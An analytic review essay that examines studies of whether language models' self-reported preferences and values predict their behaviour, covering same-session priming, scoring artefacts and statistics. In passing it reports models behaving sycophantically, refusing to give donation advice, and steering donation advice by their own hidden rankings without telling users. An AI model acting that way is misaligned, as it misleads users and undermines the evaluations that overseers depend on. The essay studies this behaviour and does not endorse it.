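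Some evidence also points against a strong effect. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the association test first, then had it write a profile of only one person and answer yes or no to a single recommendation. Its decisions were much less biased. For instance, it agreed about 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. Bai and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons bring out bias more than separate judgements do. The experiment also shows that stereotyped associations in the context don't make every later decision equally stereotyped.

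The objection most weakens a comparison between two ways of predicting bias. Bai and colleagues report that their association test predicts decisions better than embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text). The association test has a pseudo-R², a measure of how much a predictor improves the fit, of 0.097, compared with 0.015 for the embeddings. But GPT-4 made its decisions with its own association answers in its context, and without the embeddings, which the researchers computed with a different OpenAI model. Some or all of the test's advantage could come from this difference. A fair comparison would use decisions made in separate queries.

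### Four rooms and a running history

The objection can apply to only part of Tagliabue and Dung's result, because the models stated their interests in separate calls and only the later choices shared a session.

The researchers used another Claude model to extract keywords from the answers about the model's interests, and chose the most frequent ones as topics. For Claude Opus 4, "consciousness" came up 74 times in 100 answers to one of the prompts. They filled one room with 20 letters on the model's topics. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The order of the rooms changed from session to session.

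Each session began with a tour, in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in a sentence or two. It then chose where to go and what to read. Each model had ten sessions of free exploration. In another ten, the researchers began charging for entry after four letters, at 20 coins for the preferred room and 2 for the room with criticism. In a further ten, they paid the model 2 coins to enter the preferred room and 20 to enter the room with criticism.

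| Model | Free sessions that began in the preferred room | Letters from that room, free exploration | With entry costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 9 of 10 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 10 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The first room a model chose is the cleanest evidence, because the model had not yet taken any free actions that could influence the choice. A model picking at random would start in the preferred room in at least nine of ten sessions about three times in 100,000, and in all ten about once in a million. It would start there in four or more sessions about 22% of the time, so Sonnet 3.7's first choices show no clear preference.

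The prompt already contained the model's own descriptions of the rooms, and a flattering description could have primed the model to choose that room. But this doesn't explain why the room it described favourably and chose was usually the one built from interests stated in separate queries. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the basic finding for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

The percentages of letters are more open to the objection, since the model made every choice after the first with a record of its earlier ones in view. The results for individual sessions suggest that this record sometimes reduced the measured preference, rather than inflating it by drawing the model back to rooms it had already visited. In four of its ten free sessions, Sonnet 3.7 read exactly two letters from each room, which looks more like working through a list than following an interest. Opus 4's percentages also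 varied less between sessions than they would if its choices were independent. If each letter had an independent 42% chance of coming from the preferred room, the standard deviation between sessions would be about 15 points, but it was about 11. A model that can see which rooms it has visited may try to cover them all, which could hide a preference.

The models' comments also show that a statement in the context doesn't always control what the model does next. Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would visit a different room and then kept reading in the same one. In other sessions it stopped reading and wrote a series of similar diary entries, each building on the last. In those sessions the earlier text clearly affected its behaviour, but not by making it do what it had said it would.

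The strength of a preference is harder to judge from the sessions with coins. Tagliabue and Dung argue that reading even a quarter of the letters from the most expensive room suggests a strong preference. But they never told the models what the coins were for, and a single payment gave access to all the letters in a room. In every session with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so the price hardly limited its choices.

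A further problem, unrelated to priming, is that the preferred room was also the only one with open-ended conversation, while the alternatives were chores, code and insults. A model might have chosen it for that reason, whatever it had said about its interests. The researchers could have checked this by giving some models letters based on another model's stated interests. This check would work best between models with different interests, whereas Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both often named consciousness. Tagliabue and Dung write of reliable correlations between statements and behaviour, but the evidence from the rooms consists of these percentages, and only one of the four rooms reflected anything the model had said.

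Their other experiment shows how easily a prompt can shift a self-report even when the questions are kept apart. They adapted a 42-item questionnaire about psychological wellbeing and asked each item in its own API call, so no answer could influence the next. In one version, each item followed a short fictional conversation in which two people on a park bench admitted to feeling insecure. The model first had to rate whether the conversation was suitable for a newspaper. Sonnet 3.7's average total rose from 210 to 253, on a scale from 42 to 294, and Sonnet 4's rose from 170 to 202. For Opus 4, an instruction to put its reply in a code block had a larger effect than the conversation, raising its total from 178 to 204. These are large changes in the scores, but they do not show that the models' statements would have matched their behaviour any better or worse.

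### Separate prompts for principles and cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) had already treated a shared session as a source of bias. Gu, Wang and Han ask a model about a general principle, then give it specific cases in which it must choose between that principle and another. They ran each prompt separately through the companies' APIs, and they advise users of chat websites to start a new conversation for each prompt, because a model that can see its stated principle often tries to stay consistent with it. They don't report an experiment measuring this effect.

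There were 23 general questions, covering subjects such as moral dilemmas, risk and fairness. The researchers asked each in ten different wordings to estimate how often the model endorsed principle A, then compared this with how often it followed A in the specific cases:

D = |Pr(A in context) − Pr(A when asked in general)|.

D is 0 if the two rates are equal and 1 if the model always endorses a principle and never follows it, or the reverse. It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, it was 1 for GPT-4.1. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had asked for a definite choice, but it gave a neutral answer to 84% of the general questions on average.

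Priming by an earlier answer can't explain Gu and colleagues' result, because they found disagreement between stated preferences and behaviour, and their prompts shared no text. A shared session would probably have reduced D by giving the model a stated principle to follow.

But D may overstate how far the models depart from their own principles, because the general question and the cases aren't always about the same thing. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then directed a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. The researchers count the second decision as a deviation, though someone could accept one death to save five and reject two without contradiction. Another general question is whether *people* put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the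 cases, the model is told that it is Peter or Kate and asked whom it likes. Since the general question is about human behaviour and the cases involve playing a character, a difference between the answers is little evidence of whether the model acts on its own stated preferences.

### Values on a questionnaire and in everyday advice

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) match the two measurements more closely. They gave ten models a 40-item questionnaire about ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users asked for advice on subjects such as work, money and relationships. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. The models answered every query independently.

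This gave the researchers two profiles for each model, one of how highly it rated each value and one of how often it chose actions that expressed that value. The correlation between the profiles averaged only 0.32. This is probably not because the models failed to recognise the values. When the researchers told four of them to pick the action that best reflected a named value, those models were right 88.7% of the time.

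Each correlation is calculated across values, so it rests on ten data points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over ten models adds little precision because their choices in the scenarios were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The result is too imprecise to show whether models act on the values they report.

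Huang and colleagues compare this with a correlation of 0.41 among 47 people, and describe both groups as having a gap between what they know and what they do. But the people completed the values questionnaire immediately before responding to more than 100 scenarios, so they could remember their answers, which the models couldn't. The objection therefore applies to the human participants in this study. If the questionnaire made them more consistent, the true human correlation would be lower than 0.41 and closer to the models'.

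### Comparisons between models and between traits

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's values through its choices, without asking it to describe itself. They give it dilemmas in which two actions express different values. They use many such choices to compute an Elo rating for each value, which rises when the model chooses that value over highly rated ones. They then test whether models that prioritise a value more also behave in riskier ways, including on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

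An answer to a dilemma can't prime a response to HarmBench when the two are in separate prompts. But the result is a correlation across models, which doesn't show that any one model acts on its values. Models with a particular priority might also share a developer or a training method that makes them riskier. And if models differ as little in their values as Huang and colleagues found, the correlation depends on small differences.

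*The Personality Illusion* (Han and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks based on human psychology. It used separate sessions for the two, and the self-reports did not reliably predict behaviour. Priming between the measurements can't explain this mismatch, or the ones that Gu and colleagues found. But this design alone can't show whether a shared session would have made the self-reports look more predictive. Kocielnik and colleagues, including Han, later tested that.

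### Is "most" a fair description?

The designs of these studies differ more than a simple division into same-session and separate-session research would suggest:

| Study | Where the preference was elicited | Where the behaviour was measured | Text the two shared | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, correlation | Word-association test | Recommendation later in the same prompt | The model's associations, then its own profiles | Single runs of GPT-4, pooled across stereotypes |
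| Tagliabue and Dung, rooms | Separate API calls about interests | One long session per run | None from the stated interests; room descriptions and past actions within the session | Sessions of one model, compared across four rooms |
| Gu and colleagues | General question in its own prompt | Specific cases in their own prompts | None | Principles |
| Huang and colleagues | Values questionnaire | Advice scenarios in separate queries | None | Ten values |
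| Chiu and colleagues | Choices in dilemmas | HarmBench, a separate test | None | Models |
| Han and colleagues | Personality questionnaires | Behavioural tasks in separate sessions | None | Repeated runs of several models |

Only the correlation reported by Bai and colleagues fully fits the description that Slama and colleagues give of most earlier work. The experiment with four rooms fits it in part, and the other four studies keep the two measurements separate. These six studies are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the literature uses one session. But they do make it safer to say that "many" studies fit the description than that "most" do, particularly for work published since 2025.

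The description fits better if it covers only studies that report agreement within a single model. Only two of these six studies do so, and they are also the only two in which some relevant text stayed in the context. Gu, Huang and Han and their colleagues separated the measurements and found weak or unreliable agreement. We would expect this pattern if shared sessions inflated agreement, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and statistics. A clear exception is Slama and colleagues' finding that donation advice closely followed preferences the models had stated in separate queries.

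Readers can apply the same check to the preference tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. If a test only asks a model to choose between tasks, the objection doesn't apply, because there is no later behaviour to compare with the choice. If the model chooses a task and then carries it out in the same session, its choice is in the context while it works. Extra effort on the chosen task would then be weak evidence of a lasting preference, unless the model also made that effort when assigned the same task in a new session without first choosing it.

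## What happens when the same test is run in one session and in two?

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models the same questionnaires and behavioural tasks both in one session and in separate queries, and calculated how well the models' answers matched their behaviour each time. This keeps the models, tasks and statistics the same, unlike a comparison between different studies. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user's opinion, the correlation between what models said and what they did was +0.47 in one session and −0.07 in separate queries. The correlation changed much less on three other tasks.

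This experiment, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, addresses the objection more directly than any study discussed so far. But its averages are better evidence of priming than its correlations, which depend heavily on how the researchers scored behaviour.

### A questionnaire about one particular action

*The Personality Illusion*, by the same group, may have found a negative result because personality traits are too broad. Even in people, they predict specific actions only weakly. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the best-known set, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with a standard 44-item questionnaire. The model rates from 1 to 5 how well it fits descriptions such as "is talkative" or "does a thorough job". The items are the same whichever task follows.

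Their alternative was the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict particular actions. According to the theory, an action follows most directly from the intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, whether others seem to expect it (the subjective norm), and whether the person feels able to do it (perceived behavioural control). A questionnaire based on the theory therefore covers one action in one setting.

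In the version for language models, the model rates 13 statements from 1 to 7, and each statement names a policy for the coming task. Before the card game, for example, one statement reads "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", followed by the name of the game and the number of rounds. In other runs, the same 13 statements name a gain-seeking strategy instead.

| Task | What the model does | Policies the questionnaire names |
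|---|---|---|
| Risk | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds, where more cards bring larger gains and a greater chance of a loss | Loss-averse or gain-seeking play |
| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, once alone and once after the user suggests the opposite answer | Independent judgement, or deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions with a confidence rating, then rates its confidence again when shown its answer | Calibrated confidence or stable confidence |
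| Implicit bias | Assigns lists of words to social groups in six areas, such as gender and careers | Unbiased, or fast and intuitive, categorisation |

The task instructions mention none of these policies, so when the questionnaire and the task are given in separate queries, the model has no information during the task about which policy the questionnaire named.

Each model did 54 runs per task, one under each of the two policies for each of 27 settings (combinations of three short system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds). The researchers also ran a version that prompted the models with 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a set designer for television.

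The researchers scored behaviour from 0 to 1 by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. Turning over few cards gets a high score if that policy is loss aversion and a low score if it is gain-seeking. A positive correlation means the model's behaviour fits a policy better when the model endorses that policy more strongly.

### Coherence in the two arrangements

The table gives the average correlation within models for each task. The figures for honesty use the attitude items, and the others use intention.

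| Task | One session | Separate queries | Separate queries with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Risk | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

For sycophancy, separating the measurements lowered the correlation by 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.69). For honesty it fell by 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25), and for risk by 0.10, which could be due to chance. For implicit bias the correlation was negative in both arrangements, meaning that the more strongly models endorsed a policy, the less their word choices fitted it. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show it anyway. They suggest that safety training has taught models to endorse fairness without removing the underlying associations.

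The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing about behaviour, whether the test was run in one session or in two. The best trait for each task had a correlation of at most 0.07 with behaviour.

The same-session results for the Theory of Planned Behavior are similar in size to those from human studies, and the researchers describe them as human-level. This doesn't mean that models act on their intentions as reliably as people do, because human studies of intention mostly compare people with each other, not one respondent under two policies.

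The same-session correlation also depends on which questionnaire items are used. For sycophancy, the fall from +0.47 was measured using intention. The researchers had identified the subjective norm as the most relevant part of the theory, since the task is about social pressure, but its same-session correlation was only +0.19.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In one session, the correlation for sycophancy ranged from +0.95 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers combined all four tasks for each model, only two of the 11, Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, had clearly positive coherence in separate queries. Haiku 4.5 went from +0.75 in one session to +0.65 in separate queries, and Llama 3.3 70B went from +0.38 to +0.66. Qwen3 235B fell the most, from +0.72 to −0.14.

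Only four of the nine models that showed no coherence across separate sessions had lost it. The other five (GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5 72B, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had same-session correlations that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Six models were clearly coherent in one session, and two of them stayed coherent when the researchers separated the measurements. Priming that favours agreement also can't explain the result for Llama 3.3, whose statements matched its behaviour better when they were no longer in its context.

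### How far the questionnaires moved behaviour

The average behaviour gives a simpler picture, and it doesn't depend on any correlation. These are averages over the models with varied sampling settings:

| Questionnaire earlier in the session | Dilemmas on which models gave way to the user | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Planned behaviour, naming independence or loss aversion | 0% | 8.1 |
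| Planned behaviour, naming deference or gain-seeking | 43% | 18.9 |

The models almost never gave in to pressure after rating statements about independent judgement, but they did so on more than half the dilemmas when they weren't given a questionnaire first. The difference was largest for Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which gave in close to 0% of the time after the questionnaire and between 75% and 100% of the time without it. An evaluator who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same session could conclude that these models resist pressure, when they might give in most of the time in ordinary use. Kocielnik and colleagues warn of this risk in safety audits.

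Deference fell from 55% to 43% when the questionnaire included 13 statements about deferring to the user. It should have risen if the models simply did whatever the questionnaire named. The Big Five questionnaire, which has no items about users or moral dilemmas, lowered deference much further.

One explanation is that the questionnaires had two effects, one from answering any questionnaire about oneself and one from the policy it named. If so, the Big Five is a better baseline than no questionnaire. Compared with that baseline, naming independence lowered deference by 17 percentage points, from 17% to 0%, and naming deference raised it by 26 points. The card game results fit this explanation well. The average for the two policies is 13.5 cards, close to the 13.2 after the Big Five, and each policy moved the number by five or six cards in the direction it named.

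The researchers interpret the card game differently. Because 8.1 is close to 8.9, they conclude that models are loss-averse by default and that only the gain-seeking questionnaire had much effect. Both interpretations fit the averages. The comparison with the Big Five is also imperfect, because that questionnaire is more than three times as long and uses a different rating scale.

It is also unclear why a personality questionnaire makes models turn over more cards and give way less. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that it makes traits and values salient. A questionnaire about something unrelated, such as train timetables, would test this. If it had the same effect, the content of the questions wouldn't be the cause.

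Research on models' internal activity gives some reason to expect that result. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to estimate states such as wellbeing or interest from a model's internal activity, and interrupted conversations to ask the model, for instance, how happy it was from 0 to 9. Compared with an ordinary user message, the question shifted the relevant probe's estimate by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous reply shifted it just as much.

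That is a large change from a question with no emotional content. But the probe's reading was taken just as the model was about to write a single digit, so part of the change may come from the model preparing to write a number. Martorell and Bianchi also removed each question from the conversation afterwards, so their experiment doesn't show whether the change would have lasted into a later task.

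A more basic reason for caution about the levels of deference is that the separate queries may have used fewer dilemmas. The task has 52, but with personas, the data from separate queries contain 1,650 sycophancy observations, or five for each combination of model and persona. If each observation is a single dilemma, some of the difference from the same-session results could come from which dilemmas the separate queries used. That seems unlikely to explain a change from 55% to 0%, but it could matter for smaller differences.

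### The question or the answer?

The Big Five results separate the two effects of priming in the earlier equation, B = c + aT + kS + noise. The questionnaire changed average behaviour a great deal, which is a change in c. But a model that happened to rate itself slightly more agreeable on one run was no more likely to give way on that run, so there is no sign of k, the effect of the model's own statement.

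This is only weak evidence that k is zero. A model's trait scores varied by just 0.13 to 0.21 points between runs on a five-point scale, and a change in self-rated agreeableness from 4.2 to 4.4 hardly describes a different character. The comparison between the two questionnaires is also uneven. The Theory of Planned Behavior test used two opposed policies to make the model's answers and behaviour differ between runs, while the Big Five test changed only the temperature, the seed and a line of the system prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and defend it on the grounds that they wanted to test whether asking about a specific action helps. But their design doesn't separate the benefit of a specific question from the effect of naming a policy.

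A questionnaire designed for language models may not solve the problem either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) built one from 300 items covering 12 kinds of model behaviour and gave it to 25 models, but it did not predict what they did.

With the Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaire, there is good reason to suspect that the questions affect the model's later behaviour more than its answers do. All 13 statements mention the policy, and in the intention items the model rates whether it is "committed to following" the policy. The model supplies only 13 numbers. The questionnaire is therefore close to the weak instruction that the researchers describe as a confound.

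Their results also show that much of the correlation comes from the difference between the two policies. For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the data points form two clusters, one for each policy, with no smooth trend inside either. In the card game alone, the model's behaviour rises and falls with its self-report while the policy stays the same.

For each model and setting, the researchers calculated a policy contrast by subtracting the self-report under one policy from the self-report under the other. They did the same for behaviour and correlated the differences over 297 pairs. If the model's own answers had caused the priming, a larger change in endorsement should have accompanied a larger change in behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation was −0.02, even though both measurements were taken in the same session. The policy in the questionnaire strongly influenced whether models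 gave way, but the size of the change in their endorsement made no difference.

In the card game, the contrast was +0.46, so the answers may have influenced the choices. But the 297 pairs come from all 11 models, and some models may be more suggestible than others. A new policy would then change both the answers and the play of those models more, which would produce a positive contrast even if no answer influenced any choice.

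Editing only the numbers in the model's reply would settle it. *Written Once, Read Differently* makes this kind of edit for pairs of yes-or-no questions. Its two conversations are identical except for one token, the model's first "Yes" or "No", so any difference in the second answer must come from the first. The effect can be written as

κ = (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "Yes") − (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "No").

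This directly measures something like k, which the correlations in the questionnaire study can't do. The results also give reason not to assume that k is always positive. The experimenters pushed each model's internal state from "No" towards "Yes" by a fixed amount. This moved the second answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three models without instruction training, but for 96% in one chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. An earlier answer can evidently push a later one away from it, so a shared session could hide a real preference. This is one possible explanation for the result with Llama 3.3, though nobody has tested it.

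### What scoring by policy does to the correlations

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that coherence on sycophancy disappeared because the models' behaviour changed, not their self-reports. They correlated each model's self-reports in one session with its self-reports in separate queries, and then did the same for behaviour:

| Task | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
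| Sycophancy | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Risk | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation between a model's behaviour in one session and in two was −0.96 for Qwen3 235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. These results are strange, because a model that behaved unpredictably without the questionnaire would have a correlation near zero. A value of −0.96 seems to mean that the model reliably did the reverse of what it had done with the questionnaire present.

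The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the score for the deference policy is the share of dilemmas on which the model gives way, and the score for independence is one minus that share. In separate queries, the model can't know which policy the questionnaire named, so it gives way equally often in both cases. Yet its behaviour gets two different scores:

| Arrangement | Score for independence | Score for deference |
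|---|---|---|
| One session, giving way 0% or 43% of the time | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Separate queries, always giving way 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Separate queries, always giving way 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The sign of the correlation between the two arrangements depends only on whether the model gives way on more or less than half of the dilemmas. The correlation is −1 for a model that gives way 90% of the time and +1 for one that gives way 10% of the time, although both models are perfectly steady in separate queries.

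The three models with strongly negative correlations are the ones that gave way at least 75% of the time without the questionnaire, as this explanation predicts. The rule also fits the other tasks with opposite policies. In the card game, models turned over fewer than half the cards in separate queries, so loss aversion scores higher (0.72 against 0.28). It also scores higher in one session (0.75 against 0.59), and the consistency of behaviour is positive. In the implicit bias task, the models made strongly stereotyped choices in every condition, so the intuitive policy always scores higher than the unbiased one. This would produce a consistency close to +1 even if nothing else about the behaviour were stable.

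The average of −0.02 for sycophancy also doesn't mean that each model's behaviour was unrelated across the two arrangements. If every model counts equally, the models other than those three must average between +0.5 and +0.6 to bring the overall average so close to zero.

The same problem affects coherence itself. Let S₁ be a model's average endorsement of independence, S₂ its average endorsement of deference, and y the share of dilemmas on which it gives way in separate queries. With equal numbers of observations for each policy, the part of the covariance that comes from the step between them is

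(S₁ − S₂)(1 − 2y) / 4.

For a model that endorses independence more, this is positive if y is below one half and negative if y is above it. A coherence near zero across all the models could therefore be the average of some strongly coherent models and some strongly incoherent ones.

This does measure whether a model endorses the policy closer to its default behaviour, which is worth knowing. But that is roughly one fact for each model and task, and running the model under 27 similar settings mostly repeats it. The usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the observations as independent. When the researchers allowed for dependence within each model, the interval for the same-session effect on sycophancy ran from 0.09 to 0.98, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 in the main analysis.

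The negative correlation for implicit bias can also be explained without a theory of compensation. Models say they favour unbiased categorisation over the fast, intuitive kind, but make stereotyped choices whichever policy the questionnaire names, and that alone makes the correlation negative. This is a real gap between what models say and what they do, but it doesn't show that models that try harder to be fair become more biased. Across the 11 models, the slope between average intentions and average scores is close to zero.

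Honesty is harder to check because its two policies aren't opposites, so a model can be well calibrated and also keep its confidence stable. The surviving correlation of +0.53 depends mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3, with values from +0.86 to +0.97, while seven of the other eight models were at +0.15 or below. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute it to differences between models, saying that those that endorse calibrated confidence more also adjust their confidence more reliably. Their own regression contradicts this, since in separate queries the effect was −0.07 between models and +0.44 within models.

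### A ratio of two shifts

To separate priming from lasting dispositions, the researchers also compared how far a change of policy moved the models' self-reports and how far it moved their behaviour. They measured each shift as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and took the ratio:

R = shift in self-report / shift in behaviour.

A value below 1 is taken as a sign that priming dominates, since the questionnaire changed behaviour more than it changed the self-report. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that a stable disposition keeps the behaviour steady.

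| Task | Shift in self-report | Shift in behaviour | R | Coherence in separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.92 | 7.50 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Risk | 1.61 | 2.86 | 0.56 | +0.12 |
| Honesty | 4.67 | 2.28 | 2.05 | +0.53 |
| Implicit bias | 2.98 | 0.73 | 4.07 | −0.66 |

The researchers report a rank correlation of 1.0 between R and coherence in separate queries, meaning that both put the four tasks in the same order, but this ignores the signs of the correlations. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Ignoring the signs also counts the reversed result for implicit bias as the strongest coherence. With the signs included, the rank correlation is −0.2.

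The ratio's denominator, the shift in behaviour, is informative because behaviour that a questionnaire hardly moves is more likely to be stable. It is less clear why a large shift in self-reports should count as evidence of a disposition, since a model whose self-reports change whenever the question changes would usually seem to have a less stable one. Risk and honesty had similar shifts in behaviour, and their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1 largely because the questionnaire changed the self-reports about honesty nearly three times as much.

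Cohen's d also exaggerates the effect on sycophancy. The policy moved deference by 43 percentage points and card choices by about a third of their range, so the two shifts are not very different in size. But d is calculated by dividing by the spread, and after the questionnaire on independence, 99.7% of the runs had a deference rate at or near zero. That small spread makes d very large.

### The researchers' replies

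Kocielnik and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss of coherence. One was that temperature, seed and a few words of system prompt might be too little to make a model the same "individual" in two separate queries. They included the personas to test this. Personas did make self-reports more repeatable, with the correlation between sessions rising from 0.53 to 0.67 for intention and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. But no model that lacked positive coherence in separate queries gained it when given a persona. The researchers conclude that a persona changes a model's self-reports more than its behaviour.

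This is a reasonable reply to the objection about weak matching, and a useful warning for companies that give chatbots a personality. The scoring problem remains, though, because the persona experiment uses the same pairs of policies. If a model gives way on most dilemmas whichever character it plays, the step between policies still shifts its coherence in the same direction.

The researchers also note that commercial models can give different outputs to identical requests, which limits any correlation between sessions. They argue, correctly, that this noise can't explain why coherence disappeared on one task and survived on others. The scoring could explain it, though. A task would look stable if nearly all models fell on the same side of the midpoint, as with implicit bias, and coherence would seem to collapse if they fell on both sides, as with sycophancy.

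The paper's causal claim is weaker than its strongest phrases suggest. It calls the change in sycophancy direct evidence of priming, but its stated limitations acknowledge that, for this task, the experiment can't fully separate priming from a state the two measurements share, and that doing so would require access to the models' internal activity. Editing the transcript would help separate them and wouldn't cost much, since the entire experiment took about 103,000 API calls and $200.

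The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and several already had successors when the paper appeared in June 2026. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to later versions. The results also show no obvious trend with model age, because the two models that stayed coherent were Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newest in the group, and Llama 3.3, one of the older ones.

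## Do preferences stated in separate queries predict behaviour?

Stated preferences predict some behaviour almost perfectly and other behaviour hardly at all. When Kocielnik and colleagues measured models' sycophancy and their self-reports in separate queries, the two were no longer linked. But when Slama and colleagues asked five models for donation advice in separate queries, the advice followed the stated preferences very closely. The same preferences barely predicted how many reading questions the models answered correctly. Priming by an earlier answer can't explain the strong link with donation advice, and it remains to be explained why the link with accuracy is so much weaker.

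### Measuring the preferences

Slama and colleagues label their five frontier models A to E and disclose only that A and B come from one company and C, D and E from another. They ran all five at temperature 1 with as little written reasoning as the settings allowed, because they wanted automatic rather than deliberate responses.

For every pair of the 72 entities, the prompt asked which has "the most positive impact on the world". The researchers repeated each of the 2,556 pairs five times, which makes 12,780 queries per model. They then turned the choices into Elo ratings. In each of the five rounds, every entity starts at 1500 and receives a single update at the end:

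rating = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins).

Each entity meets 71 others in a round and all start equal, so its expected number of wins is 35.5. An entity that won every comparison would finish with 2,636 points, and one that lost them all would finish with 364. Every win earns the same number of points, unlike in chess, where beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. This is only a minor problem because each entity faces all the others.

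As a second measure, the models directly ranked 36 of the 72 entities from best to worst for the world, because they couldn't handle all of them in one query. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders was .91 to .92 in all five models. The other correlations from this experiment are also Spearman.

The second measure also avoids a flaw in the first. The researchers ran five rounds, so they showed each pair three times in one order and twice in the other. A model that always picked the first name would therefore give extra wins to entities that started out first. If the donation task used the same starting order, that model's measured preferences and advice would agree perfectly, even though it had no preferences. But the ranking prompts shuffled the list each time, so such a model couldn't have produced matching rankings.

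Slama and colleagues also had the models sort the entities alphabetically, by both methods. The two alphabetical orders correlated at .999 or higher, so the models can follow instructions to compare and rank names. Alphabetical order barely correlated with preference order (.06 to .09), so the models weren't giving the same habitual order regardless of the question.

The control also shows that consistency alone is little evidence of a preference. The models sorted entities alphabetically even more consistently than by positive impact, but nobody would conclude that they prefer early letters. Two methods will agree on any judgement that a model can make reliably. Agreement of .91 shows that the models' judgement of the entities is stable, but only a behavioural test can show whether that judgement influences anything else.

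### The results for each model

In this table, a positive correlation always means that the model treated its preferred entities more favourably.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | .94 | .96 | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Division of $100,000 among 36 entities | .91 | .80 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Fewer refusals to give donation advice | .57 | .76 | .83 | .66 | .81 |
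| Reading accuracy, 9,427 questions | .15 | .55 | .64 | −.24 | −.10 |
| Reading accuracy, 3,270 other questions | .21 | .38 | .59 | −.29 | .07 |
| Fewer refusals to answer reading questions | no refusals | no refusals | .69 | −.54 | .23 |

### Donation advice

In the donation prompt, a user has won $1,000 in a lottery and asks which of two entities should get it. The prompt is otherwise very similar to the preference question. Both give two names, ask the model to pick one without explaining why, and say that the choice is subjective. Slama and colleagues included that last statement because models often refused to choose. They acknowledge that it may have given the models implicit permission to bring their own preferences into the advice.

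The donation advice seems closer to a third measure of preference than to a separate behaviour. An adviser would normally recommend the charity they think does more good, so the two prompts are nearly the same question. The advice agreed with the pairwise preferences at .94 to .98, more closely than the two measures of preference agreed with each other, though this comparison is rough because the direct ranking covers only half the entities and uses a different format.

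The prompt for dividing $100,000 goes further by asking for different amounts, "with more donated to more useful" entities, which tells the model to base the amounts on its judgement of the entities. Slama and colleagues write that all the preference-related behaviour emerged without instructions to act on preferences, but that is doubtful for this task. The correlations were still lower than for pairwise advice, perhaps because five replies with 36 amounts each are a noisier measure than thousands of choices.

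The finding still matters for the priming objection, because Model P would have given advice unrelated to its stated preferences here, and none of the five models did. A user who asks one of them where to donate will get advice that reflects the model's own ranking, and won't be told that the model has one.

### Refusals to advise

Refusing is less similar to answering the preference question, because the prompt doesn't ask the model to decide whether to help. For most measurements, the researchers kept refusals rare by starting the model's reply with a statement of compliance or by instructing the model to start with one. To study refusals, they did neither, asked about every pair six times, and counted the attempts needed to get a valid answer. If 100 attempts produced no valid answer, they stopped and recorded 101.

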